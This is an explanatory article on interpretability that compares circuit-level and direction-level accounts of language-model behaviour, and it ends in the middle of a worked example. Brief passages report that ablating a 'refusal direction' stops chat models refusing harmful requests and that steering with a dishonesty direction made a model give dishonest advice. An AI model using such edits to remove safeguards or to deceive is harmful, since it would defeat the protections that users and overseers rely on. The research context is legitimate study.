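# Explaining language-model behaviour with linear directions instead of circuits

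## What does it mean to explain a behaviour by a direction rather than a circuit?

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every word that could come next. Engineers choose the layout, and training sets the weights, of which there are often billions. Nobody can tell why a model behaves as it does simply by reading its weights, so researchers in the field of interpretability look for ways to explain its behaviour.

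Some researchers look for the circuit behind a behaviour, meaning the parts of the model that compute it and how they connect. Others look for a direction, which is a pattern in the model's internal numbers that tracks the behaviour and can be altered to change it. Tracing a circuit takes a lot of manual work, whereas researchers can find a direction with a few dozen prompts and some averaging. They have used directions to account for refusals, lying, displays of emotion and many other behaviours, but they disagree about how much these accounts explain.

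### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use because it is small enough to study in detail, that vector has 768 entries. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Every token position has its own, and whatever one layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token.

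A layer has two parts. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. The attention heads move information between positions, and GPT-2 small has 12 of them in each of its 12 layers. At every position a head computes a vector called a query and compares it with a vector called a key at each position up to that point. Where query and key match well, the head "attends" strongly, which means that it copies a large share of information from there into the residual stream at its own position. Where a head attends and what it copies are separate properties, and researchers can study them separately. If x is the residual stream entering an attention layer and h₁ to h₁₂ are the heads, the stream leaving it is

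x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x).

After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the residual stream at the final position with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each result is a raw score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

### Directions, steering and ablation

The 768 numbers of an activation can serve as the coordinates of a point in 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector v of length one. The projection of an activation x onto v, written v·x, measures how far x extends along v and is calculated by multiplying x and v entry by entry and adding the products. Researchers interpret the projection as the strength of whatever v represents.

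In three dimensions, for example, let v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let x = (2, 1, 5). The projection of x onto v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x' = x + a·v

With a = 3, the activation becomes (2, 1, 5) + (1.8, 2.4, 0) = (3.8, 3.4, 5), and its projection rises from 2 to 5. A negative a lowers the projection.

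Directional ablation takes out whatever lies along the direction:

x' = x − (v·x)v

Ablating the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the activation (2, 1, 5) gives (2, 1, 5) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 5), whose projection onto v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The third number stays the same because v's third component is zero. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, however strong the concept already was, whereas ablation brings every projection to zero and so changes activations with larger projections more.

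If a direction is removed at only one layer, later layers can write it back into the residual stream. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024), which studies why chat models refuse harmful requests, therefore removes the direction at every layer and token position.

Most neurons (single entries of an activation) don't stand for just one concept, so representing a concept usually takes a direction that combines several neurons. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, give the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly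 perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

Superposition, which represents more concepts than there are dimensions, causes interference between concepts, but a network can tolerate this when few concepts are active at once. For example, suppose five concepts have directions spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions. When only concept 1 is active, the projections onto the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative values to zero leaves only concept 1, with a value of 0.69. When concepts 1 and 3 are both active, the same procedure removes both and leaves only concept 2, which was not active. Interference also means that steering along one direction disturbs every concept whose direction is not perpendicular to it.

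Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover the separate directions of overlapping concepts without having to guess beforehand what they are. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained on the activations of a finished model. It learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, …, usually far more than the activation has dimensions, and approximates each activation x as a sum b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a fixed offset and the f's are strengths. Training rewards an accurate copy and penalises the use of many directions at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. The learned directions have no labels, so someone has to look at the texts on which each direction is active and decide what, if anything, it stands for.

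### What a circuit looks like

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the usual reference for a circuit worked out in detail. It studied one narrow skill of GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The rule is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Researchers still use the task as a benchmark, though a more recent audit, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), puts the same model's accuracy at 79.7%. The two figures may well measure different things, since the 99.3% only compares the two names.

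The basic tool for finding which parts of a model an answer depends on is activation patching. Researchers run the model on one sentence and save an activation, then run it on another sentence and replace the model's activation at the matching point with the saved one. If the answer changes, it depended on that activation. Wang and colleagues used this as a supplement to path patching, their own finer version, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as those that reach the logits without passing through another head. They took the saved activations from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, so a patched head kept the information about grammar but lost the information about who was who.

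"Interpretability in the Wild" worked backwards from the model's answer. Patching the direct route to the logits picked out three heads in the late layers that attend from the last token to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The paper calls these Name Mover Heads, and it checked the label by computing what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the Negative Name Movers, lower the score of the name they attend to. The paper speculates that they hedge against confident mistakes.

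The Name Movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because of four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject), which were found by patching the routes into the Name Movers' queries. These heads attend to the second "John", and their output to the residual stream steers the Name Movers' attention away from the first. Further experiments separated this output into two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. The position signal mattered more.

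The heads one step further back supply the position. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" directly to the first. Induction Heads find the position indirectly, by matching on a copy of "John" that Previous Token Heads have already written into the stream at the token after its first occurrence. Patching in outputs with a changed position reduced the logit gap by at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. Changing the name but not the position produced less than 8% of that reduction.

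Surprisingly, knocking out all three Name Movers at once shrank the logit gap by only 5%, because other heads that normally do something else took over the copying. The circuit includes eight of these heads as Backup Name Movers, which bring its total to 26 heads in seven classes.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit by replacing every head outside it with that head's average output. The remaining 26 heads preserved 87% of the logit gap. A harsher test compares the circuit with the whole model after removing the same heads from both. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the two very differently, with a discrepancy as large as 87% of the original gap. The paper also left the MLPs unanalysed and could not explain why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do.

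However, the circuit did lead to a prediction that a second mention of Mary should confuse the model if it depends on spotting a duplicate. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The authors concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, with enough effort.

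### What a direction leaves open

Someone explaining the same task by a direction might find that the residual stream at the last token contains a variable for where the repeated name first appeared, and that pushing this variable one way makes the model answer "John". That would be a testable causal claim. It would leave out the four heads that write the variable, the three that use it, the two routes by which the position got there, and the eight spare heads. A direction-level explanation identifies something inside the model and describes its effect, but not how the model computes it or how later layers turn it into words.

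The two kinds of explanation are compatible. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier definition of a circuit used meaningful directions as nodes, whereas they used attention heads. Under the earlier definition, a direction can be one node of a circuit whose connections nobody has traced yet.

Golechha and Dao (2024), in *Challenges in Mechanistically Interpreting Model Representations*, give an example of such an isolated node. They computed a direction for dishonesty in Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model with seven billion weights, and added it at one layer. The model then gave dishonest advice on all 20 of their test questions, but further tests refuted two guesses about why. The first guess was that the direction just raises the logits of dishonest words. When they multiplied it with the model's output vectors, however, the top token was "fake" at a probability of 0.7%, closely followed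 by fragments like "ango" and "rub". The second guess was that the direction only forces a bad first word, such as "No", and the rest follows, but the model needed further pushes at some later tokens.

They object that directions do not explain how a model works, but they also criticise circuits. In their view, almost every skill that circuit researchers had explained by then was too simple to need deep learning. Researchers had also built the prompts so that the answer was one token in a known position. Honesty cannot be judged from one such token. In one of their examples, the reply opens by advising a student to confess to cheating and goes on to recommend a lie. A method that scores the first token would count that reply as honest. This is a serious limit on the style of analysis that worked for the Mary and John example, and the main practical reason to want an alternative.

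### The top-down programme

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, turned that practical reason into a principle. They argued that researchers should take representations, the patterns of activity across a whole layer, as the basic unit of analysis rather than neurons or circuits, and called this top-down transparency. Steering with vectors already existed, but they added a general case for it and demonstrations covering honesty, emotion, power-seeking and bias. In the best-known of these, methods that made models more honest raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions invite popular misconceptions. By the time of the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), the standard approach was to locate a concept's representation with contrasting pairs of inputs, then modify it to control the output.

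The philosophical frame came from neuroscience, where Barack and Krakauer's *Two views on the cognitive brain* had distinguished two ways to explain cognition. On the Sherringtonian view, cognition results from signals passing between specific neurons in specific circuits, so an explanation has to follow the wiring. On the Hopfieldian view, cognition consists of movements within representational spaces, or transformations between them, which populations of neurons implement, and the connections between individual neurons are a secondary detail. Barack and Krakauer favoured the Hopfieldian view for cognition. Zou and colleagues put circuit research on the Sherringtonian side and their own work on the Hopfieldian side.

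Zou and colleagues gave several reasons for studying directions rather than circuits. Circuits take considerable manual effort to find. Complex systems also often have regularities at a higher level that are not visible in their parts. Psychology, for example, may in principle follow from neurotransmitters, but psychologists don't usually study it that way. Finally, some neural networks keep working after researchers delete entire layers, and there are similar findings in language models. Zou and colleagues called these results incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

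That last argument proves less than they claim. GPT-2 small also keeps working when it loses its Name Mover heads, and Wang and colleagues were able to identify the heads that took over. Redundancy makes a circuit larger and harder to verify, but a circuit can still explain the behaviour. The argument from effort is stronger. It took 26 heads to account for most of one grammatical rule in a very small model, and a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, found heads that did not fit the same description.

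The two approaches are less opposed than their slogans suggest. An appendix to *Representation Engineering* recommends research on both representations and circuits, and work that connects them. Neuroscientists have been trying to make a similar connection. Barack and Krakauer both spoke at *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, a 2023 session at the computational neuroscience conference CCN.

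### A project that changed its plan

The result that did most to popularise directions began as a search for a circuit. In *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the post that previewed their paper, Arditi, Obeso and their co-authors describe trying to find the "refusal circuit" in chat models. They used activation patching, path patching and a related technique to find the heads and neurons that contribute to a refusal. This gave them a rough outline of a circuit but little insight, so they moved to a higher level of abstraction.

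Arditi and colleagues hypothesised that many harmful requests lead to one intermediate variable in the residual stream, and that this variable puts the model into a refusing mode. If so, erasing the variable should stop refusals, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless requests. They report both effects in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

A footnote in the post offers a guess about why the circuit was so unhelpful. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. According to the footnote, recent research suggests that fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. It refines existing circuits, or nudges activations towards regions that trigger the wanted behaviour, and creates few new mechanisms. If refusal comes from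 such a nudge, there may be no dedicated refusal circuit to find, and a direction is the natural description of what changed. The idea is attractive, but it was proposed in retrospect and the post doesn't test it. It also assumes that refusal develops only in fine-tuning, which the post states without evidence.

"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" acknowledges that it does not explain how the model computes the direction from a harmful request, or how later layers turn it into the text of a refusal. It also leaves open what the direction represents. "Refusal direction" is a label of convenience, and the direction might be closer to harm or danger, or to no concept that people have a name for.

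Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, later commented under the post that the direction had been a fallback idea, which Arditi came up with using some of his partial results from the search for a circuit. Nanda had not expected much of the paper at the time, because he already took it as standard wisdom that most concepts are single directions. He now counts it among the most influential papers he has supervised. He thinks it fits his later turn to "pragmatic" interpretability, but doubts that it caused that turn.

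## Why would a language model store concepts as directions?

A direction can explain a behaviour only if the model represents the relevant concept as a direction. The model's activations are lists of numbers, which could encode a concept in other ways. For example, a model could mark sarcasm by thousands of scattered points in activation space with no common line through them. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models use directions instead. Much of interpretability depends on this hypothesis, and researchers often assume it without testing it for the concept they are studying.

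### From word analogies to a hypothesis

The idea comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that a network learns for single words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that the differences between some pairs of these vectors were nearly equal:

queen − king ≈ woman − man

If word embeddings represent relations as directions, one vector captures the step from male to female, and adding it to "king" gives a point close to "queen". But whether word vectors looked linear depended heavily on which relations a test contained. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word embeddings, scored 75% on questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", but below 30% on a larger test that Gladkova and colleagues introduced in 2016.

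In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to neural networks in general. They proposed that an activation is a sum of directions, one for each feature, weighted by the features' strengths. Sparse autoencoders are meant to recover this sum. The features can be complicated, non-linear functions of the text, and only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. They added that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which later caused a good deal of trouble.

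Lee and colleagues counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022, three of them about other subjects, and 447 new ones in 2025.

### What exactly does the hypothesis claim?

In a 2024 essay, Lewis Smith distinguished two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong form holds that all the features a network uses are linear directions. A single counterexample refutes it, and researchers have found several, such as the circle on which some models place the days of the week. The weak form holds only that some features are directions. It is much harder to refute, because a defender can treat any feature that isn't a direction as an exception.

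Evidence for the weak form also generalizes poorly across concepts and models. Lee and colleagues point out that, of two well-known studies of "gender", one compared words like "king" and "queen" while the other looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses. Finding a direction for one of these concepts is no evidence of a direction for the other, and finding a direction in one model is weak evidence that another model has it.

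Park and colleagues made the hypothesis more precise. They started from counterfactual pairs, such as "king" and "queen", that differ in only one concept, and distinguished three claims:

- Subspace: the differences between all such pairs lie in one shared subspace, which for a simple two-valued concept is a line.
- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from an activation.
- Intervention: adding a steering vector changes the concept.

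At the last layer the model's own arithmetic connects these claims. Let x be the final activation and u(y) the stored output vector for token y (its unembedding), so that the logit of y is x·u(y). Softmax divides each exponentiated logit by the same total, which cancels when we compare two tokens:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = x·u(queen) − x·u(king) = x·m, where m = u(queen) − u(king)

The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are therefore a linear measurement of x along m. If the difference for "woman" and "man" points the same way, one direction measures gender for both pairs.

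Steering with m leaves other concepts unchanged only if their measuring directions are perpendicular to m, and the model's behaviour does not determine which directions are perpendicular. For example, if x = (2, 1) and u(y) = (1, 3), the logit is 5. If we double the first entry of every activation and halve the first entry of every output vector, the logit is still 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 3 = 5, and no probability changes. But the measuring directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were perpendicular, become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), whose dot product is −0.75. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that any invertible matrix can transform the output vectors without changing the predictions, as long as the activations undergo the matching inverse transformation.

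Park and colleagues therefore replaced the ordinary dot product with what they call the causal inner product. Under it, causally separable concepts, meaning concepts that can vary independently (such as a word's gender and its language), are perpendicular. In its concrete form the product of two measuring directions m and m' is

⟨m, m'⟩ = mᵀ Σ⁻¹ m'

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, a table of how their entries vary together across the vocabulary. As *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains, this is equivalent to whitening the space, which means rescaling it until the output vectors vary equally in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products.

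The causal inner product also converts a concept's measuring direction m into a steering direction, s = Σ⁻¹m. Adding a·s to an activation changes the measurement of a second concept, with measuring direction m', by a·mᵀΣ⁻¹m', which is zero if the two concepts are separable. Measuring a concept and steering it therefore usually require different vectors. The method still depends on finding clean word pairs, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that word pairs alone make it hard to isolate the concept.

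Park and colleagues found linear representations in the open model LLaMA-2 7B for gender, English-to-French translation and country-to-capital, among others, but not for part-whole relations. Separable concepts were nearly perpendicular, as the theory predicts, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because meaningless vectors would be expected to be nearly perpendicular too. Golechha and Nandi pointed out in 2024 that random concepts also become nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions is typically about 1/√n, or 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. Later work cited by Lee and colleagues found that whitening can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when no concepts are separable.

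Yao, Li and Liu (2026) go further in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* and argue that there are several hypotheses here. A steering vector and a probe are both lists of d numbers, but they transform differently under a change of coordinates. If every activation x becomes Ax, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A to give the same readings. Researchers can switch between such objects without noticing. For example, Arditi and colleagues added their refusal vector at its original length, but used only its direction when they removed it from activations. Yao and colleagues consider both operations valid, but object to treating them as evidence about a single object. They also note that none of the usual versions of the hypothesis requires angles, although much of the evidence for them consists of cosines.

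Lee and colleagues suggest a practical remedy. Anyone who claims that a concept is linear should name the model, the layer (more exactly, the place in the model where the activation was read), the feature and the dataset. They should also choose between two claims:

- Formation: some matrix W and offset b exist such that W·x + b predicts the feature's value on that dataset with an average error below a tolerance fixed beforehand.
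- Use: changing the representation in a specified way changes the model's output as it should if the feature had really changed.

A good probe supports only the claim about formation. A model can contain information that a probe reads easily but no later layer uses, so a claim about use needs an intervention. This proposal makes the hypothesis much less sweeping, but improves it by replacing one general claim about neural networks with a very large number of small ones that can be shown to be false.

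### Linear steps inside the model

The simplest reason to expect directions is that a transformer mostly does linear arithmetic. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and applies a simple non-linear function. It can therefore respond in one step to a concept that lies along a direction, by using that direction as its weights, whereas the model needs extra layers to extract a concept with some other shape. Elhage and colleagues make this argument and add two others. A layer naturally produces directions when its neurons match inputs against templates, because a neuron responds more strongly when the match is closer. Directions may also help a model to generalise, since whatever a later layer learns to do with a direction carries over to new inputs.

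These arguments are about convenience, so they don't rule out non-linear representations. Elhage and colleagues construct some and claim only that they are generally inefficient. A network that needs to save space or has spare layers might still use them. Lee and colleagues call it largely speculative that networks tend to store concepts in ways that take little computation to retrieve.

### What next-token training adds

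In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) tried to derive linearity from the training process. In their simplified picture, a hidden list of yes-or-no concepts lies behind every text. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines some of them, such as royalty, but leaves gender open. The next word, "king" or "queen", then determines gender. They also assume that every combination of concept values has its own token, which guarantees that some pairs of tokens differ in exactly one concept.

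Their first theorem concerns contexts that leave gender open. Suppose that the odds of male to female are the same in all of them, whatever else the context reveals, and that the model has learned these odds correctly. Then for every such context x, x·(u(queen) − u(king)) equals x·(u(woman) − u(man)), because both equal the same log-odds. The vectors u(queen) − u(king) and u(woman) − u(man) must therefore be parallel, apart from any component that is perpendicular to every such x.

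The assumption holds if concepts are independent of each other, but in real text they are not. "The nurse is a" and "The ruler of a kingdom is a" both leave gender open, but we would expect the odds of a male rather than a female word coming next to differ between them. Jiang and colleagues agree that the condition is strict, so their main result does not rely on it.

That route starts from contexts that do settle gender, where the correct probability of the wrong word is zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training can always reduce the error a little more by lengthening the difference vector. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) for a context that requires a female word and (0, −1) for one that requires a male word, and let (p, q) be the difference between the female and the male output vector. In the simplified loss that Jiang and colleagues analyse, the error is e⁻ᵖ + e⁻𐞥.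 With a step size of one, each step of gradient descent, the procedure that moves weights towards lower error, adds e⁻ᵖ to p and e⁻𐞥 to q. The smaller entry therefore increases by more, which turns the vector as it grows.

Suppose the difference vector for queen and king starts at (3, 0) and the one for woman and man starts at (0, 2), so the two are perpendicular. After a thousand steps they are about (6.93, 6.91) and (6.91, 6.92), both almost exactly on the diagonal. They became parallel, though nothing in training rewarded this, because both pairs had the same two contexts, and those contexts alone determine the direction in which gradient descent settles.

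The theorem covers a small part of real training. It keeps the context activations fixed and trains only the output vectors on one concept, whereas real training changes everything at once. But in simulations, Jiang and colleagues found linear representations even where the odds did not meet the condition of their first theorem, and some of their predictions held in LLaMA-2. They also argue that gradient descent can make independent concepts nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. That would help explain why researchers often get sensible results from plain cosines, even though the model's predictions do not determine those cosines.

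Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption that one can read the concepts off the text with certainty. In their analysis the final activation is approximately

x ≈ A·log p(c | context) + b

where log p(c | context) lists the log-probability of every combination of concept values given the context, and A and b are fixed. The activation would then be a linear function of how likely each interpretation is. The approximation gets better as the text leaves less doubt about the concepts. It also requires the model to have learned the true distribution of next tokens, along with some conditions on how much that distribution can vary.

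According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a related theorem shows that, under certain conditions, if one model has a linear property, so does every model with the same output distribution. This suggests that linearity is more than an accident of one training run.

### Is there room for so many directions?

Superposition lets a model store more concepts than it has dimensions, but until recently it was unclear how many it could store and still read linearly. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two requirements, and a model can meet the first without meeting the second. Linear representation means that an activation is a weighted sum of concept vectors, as Elhage and colleagues proposed. Linear accessibility means that a dot product with a probe recovers each concept's strength.

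Suppose there are m concepts, of which at most k are active at once. A classical result shows that about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough if the model can use any decoding method. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that about k²·log m dimensions are enough, and that no arrangement can do much better. In both cases, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, because m appears only inside a logarithm. But doubling the number of active concepts roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear decoding, while it only about doubles them if any decoding method is allowed.

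The square comes from interference between concepts. When a probe measures one concept, each of the k active concepts adds a small error. To keep the total error below a tolerance ε for every input, each contribution has to stay below about ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be at least on the order of k²/ε². The logarithm comes from requiring every pair of concepts to stay within the limit.

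Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, objects that this is a worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign and add up. For a typical input, some errors are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel and about k·log m dimensions suffice. With a million concepts, 20 of them active, a tolerance of 0.5, no noise and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula gives about 3,060 dimensions. The same kind of bound gives roughly 100,000 for a random arrangement that must work for every possible input.

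Vompa's lower figure is for random concept directions, and real ones probably aren't random. The directions for "Christmas" and "December" may be similar, which helps when the two concepts occur together, as they usually do, but can cause errors with "Christmas in July".

The capacity results answer an objection to the hypothesis, but they don't explain why a model would use directions that a linear probe can read. If anything, they favour non-linear decoding, which needs no more space and in the worst case needs much less. Vompa notes that transformers can in principle decode this way, which would let them pack concepts more densely than any linear probe could read. The results of Garg and colleagues also give less reason to expect separate concepts to lie at right angles. A concept's probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' representation vectors, but those vectors may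 overlap considerably with each other.

### The Othello board

The best-known test of the hypothesis uses Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and capture the opponent's discs by enclosing them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Non-linear probes could recover the state of the board from the model's activations, but linear probes did poorly, which seemed to show clearly that the representation was non-linear.

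Earlier probes had classified each square as black, white or empty. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead used probes that classified each square as empty or as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. The table shows the probes' accuracy in the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring layers.

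| Probe | Lowest layer score | Highest layer score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

Guessing the most common state of each square at each move is right 61.8% of the time, so the weakest linear probe for colour had learned almost nothing.

Simple arithmetic explains the gap. A disc can be coded as +1 if it belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and the turn as +1 if it is Black's and −1 if it is White's. The disc's colour is then the product of the two numbers (+1 for black), and no weighted sum of them can separate black from white in all four cases. A non-linear probe can learn the product, but the product is of little use for predicting legal moves, because the rules are the same for both players and legal moves depend only on which discs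 belong to the player to move and which to the opponent.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's internal representation of the board. In 1,000 test positions, they added a direction to the residual stream at every layer to change a disc's owner, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors per position without the edit and 0.10 with it. The original, more elaborate method, which edited activations through a non-linear probe, averaged 0.12. In Lee and colleagues' terms, the probes are evidence of formation and the edits are evidence of use.

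The Othello result can be seen as a success for the hypothesis, which led researchers to look for a linear feature that others had missed. It also shows how hard the hypothesis is to refute, because someone who doesn't find a direction can always propose a different feature. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance non-linearly and squared distance linearly, and the square may be the more natural quantity for a model that computes gravity. The Othello result is more than a change of labels because researchers could also use the new feature to control the model's moves precisely. A failed linear probe for "honesty" or "danger" might likewise mean only that the model uses different concepts from the researcher's.

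### Which relations become linear?

Even if training favours linear structure, some concepts should be represented more linearly than others. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the training data explains the difference. They studied factual relations, such as the one linking France to Paris, and approximated each with a single formula, o ≈ W·s + b, where s is the activation at the subject ("France") in a middle layer and o is the final activation from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). They estimated W and b from eight examples of the relation.

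They scored each formula by using it to edit the activation of one subject so that the model would give another subject's answer. A successful edit might make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and object occurred together in the training data. It correlated less with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) occurred at all.

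Average success passed 90% once pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B (seven billion weights), 2,000 for GPT-J (six billion) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B (one billion). Larger models may therefore need less exposure, though three models are too few to tell. In the OLMo models, which have published snapshots from different points in training, it made no difference whether a relation crossed the threshold early or late.

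Models know frequent facts best, but the score seems to measure more than knowledge. When asked which constellation a star belongs to, OLMo-7B answered correctly 84% of the time after a few examples, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. These stars and constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. The model evidently recalls such facts without a single linear formula, and Merullo and colleagues leave open how it does so.

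The evidence is only a correlation, because nobody retrained a model with the frequencies changed. "Linear" also has a looser meaning here than in the rest of the debate, since a full matrix W that maps one activation to another can express much more than a single direction can. Still, the finding is consistent with an earlier problem with GloVe, whose success also depended on the relation, and it gives some reason to be cautious about directions for rare or specialised concepts.

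### The theory and the evidence concern different layers

The proofs by Park et al., Jiang et al. and Liu et al. all start from the fact that, after the last layer, the model multiplies its activation by the output vectors and applies softmax. The theorems don't cover activations at earlier layers, because later layers transform these non-linearly before the model makes a prediction.

Most of the best experimental results come from those earlier layers. Lee and colleagues list studies of sentiment, toxicity and political perspective in which probing or steering worked best in the middle of the model. In one study of refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, hallucination, persuasion and pessimism, layer 15 of a 28-layer model was the most effective. The non-linear representations in their survey turned up most often in the last layer, where the theory gives the strongest reason to expect linear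 ones. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. They cite one explanation of why middle layers often give better representations in general, but it doesn't explain why those representations should be linear.

The other arguments don't establish that intermediate layers store concepts as directions. Garg and colleagues analyse these layers, but they assume linearity and ask how many concepts would fit. Elhage and colleagues' convenience argument applies to every layer, because each one begins with a linear step. It may well be the right explanation, but it is an informal argument about efficiency. Until someone turns it into a theorem or a more precise prediction, the case for directions in intermediate layers rests on experiments with particular concepts in particular models.

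## How is a direction found, and what does a difference in means assume?

Researchers have to estimate a direction inside a model before they can test it. The most widely used estimate is the difference in means, which is the average activation on one half of a contrast set minus the average on the other half. The subtraction is trivial, but it is hard to choose the prompts and to work out what else the resulting vector contains.

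### From prompts to a direction

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Build a contrast set: two groups of prompts that differ in the concept and, as far as possible, in nothing else.
2. Run the model on all the prompts and record its activations at several layers and token positions.
3. For each layer and position, average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other.
4. Choose one layer and position by trying out the vectors on held-out prompts, meaning prompts that played no part in the averages.
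5. Decide how much of the vector to add when steering.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour. The two prompts in a pair share a request and template, but one brings out the behaviour and the other suppresses it. The activations come from the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply. The paper warns that researchers use "difference of means" loosely for several related methods, such as taking the difference within a single pair of prompts or averaging over many pairs.

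Pairing prompts doesn't change the calculation, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairing helps because each prompt has a partner with the same subject and wording. However, one unusual pair can dominate the result. If three pairs give differences of (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 8), the average is (0.67, 2.67), which points mostly in the direction of the third pair's difference. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* therefore scales each difference to length one before adding them, which gives (2, 1) in this example. This is the best estimate if the scaled differences scatter evenly around the concept's true direction.

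The held-out prompts in step 4 matter because there are many candidate vectors. A model with 80 layers and five plausible token positions produces 400, and the best of these will look good partly by luck. "Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering" also screens the prompts. Steering towards a behaviour must change a blinded judge's rating of that behaviour, and by at least 1.5 times the largest side effect on any other behaviour in the study.

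The right amount of the direction to add depends on the model and layer, because activation vectors are much longer in some than in others. One solution is to set the strength relative to the average length of the residual stream vectors at the chosen layer. Another is to add the difference in means at its original length, which moves the average negative example exactly onto the average positive one.

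### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates. The average is (1, 0) for positive examples and (−1, 0) for negative ones, and there are equally many of each. Within each class the activations follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with covariance matrix

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

so each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8.

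The difference in means is δ = (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0). A classifier that uses this direction labels an activation positive if its first coordinate is above zero. It is right 84% of the time, because 84% of a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 lies above zero.

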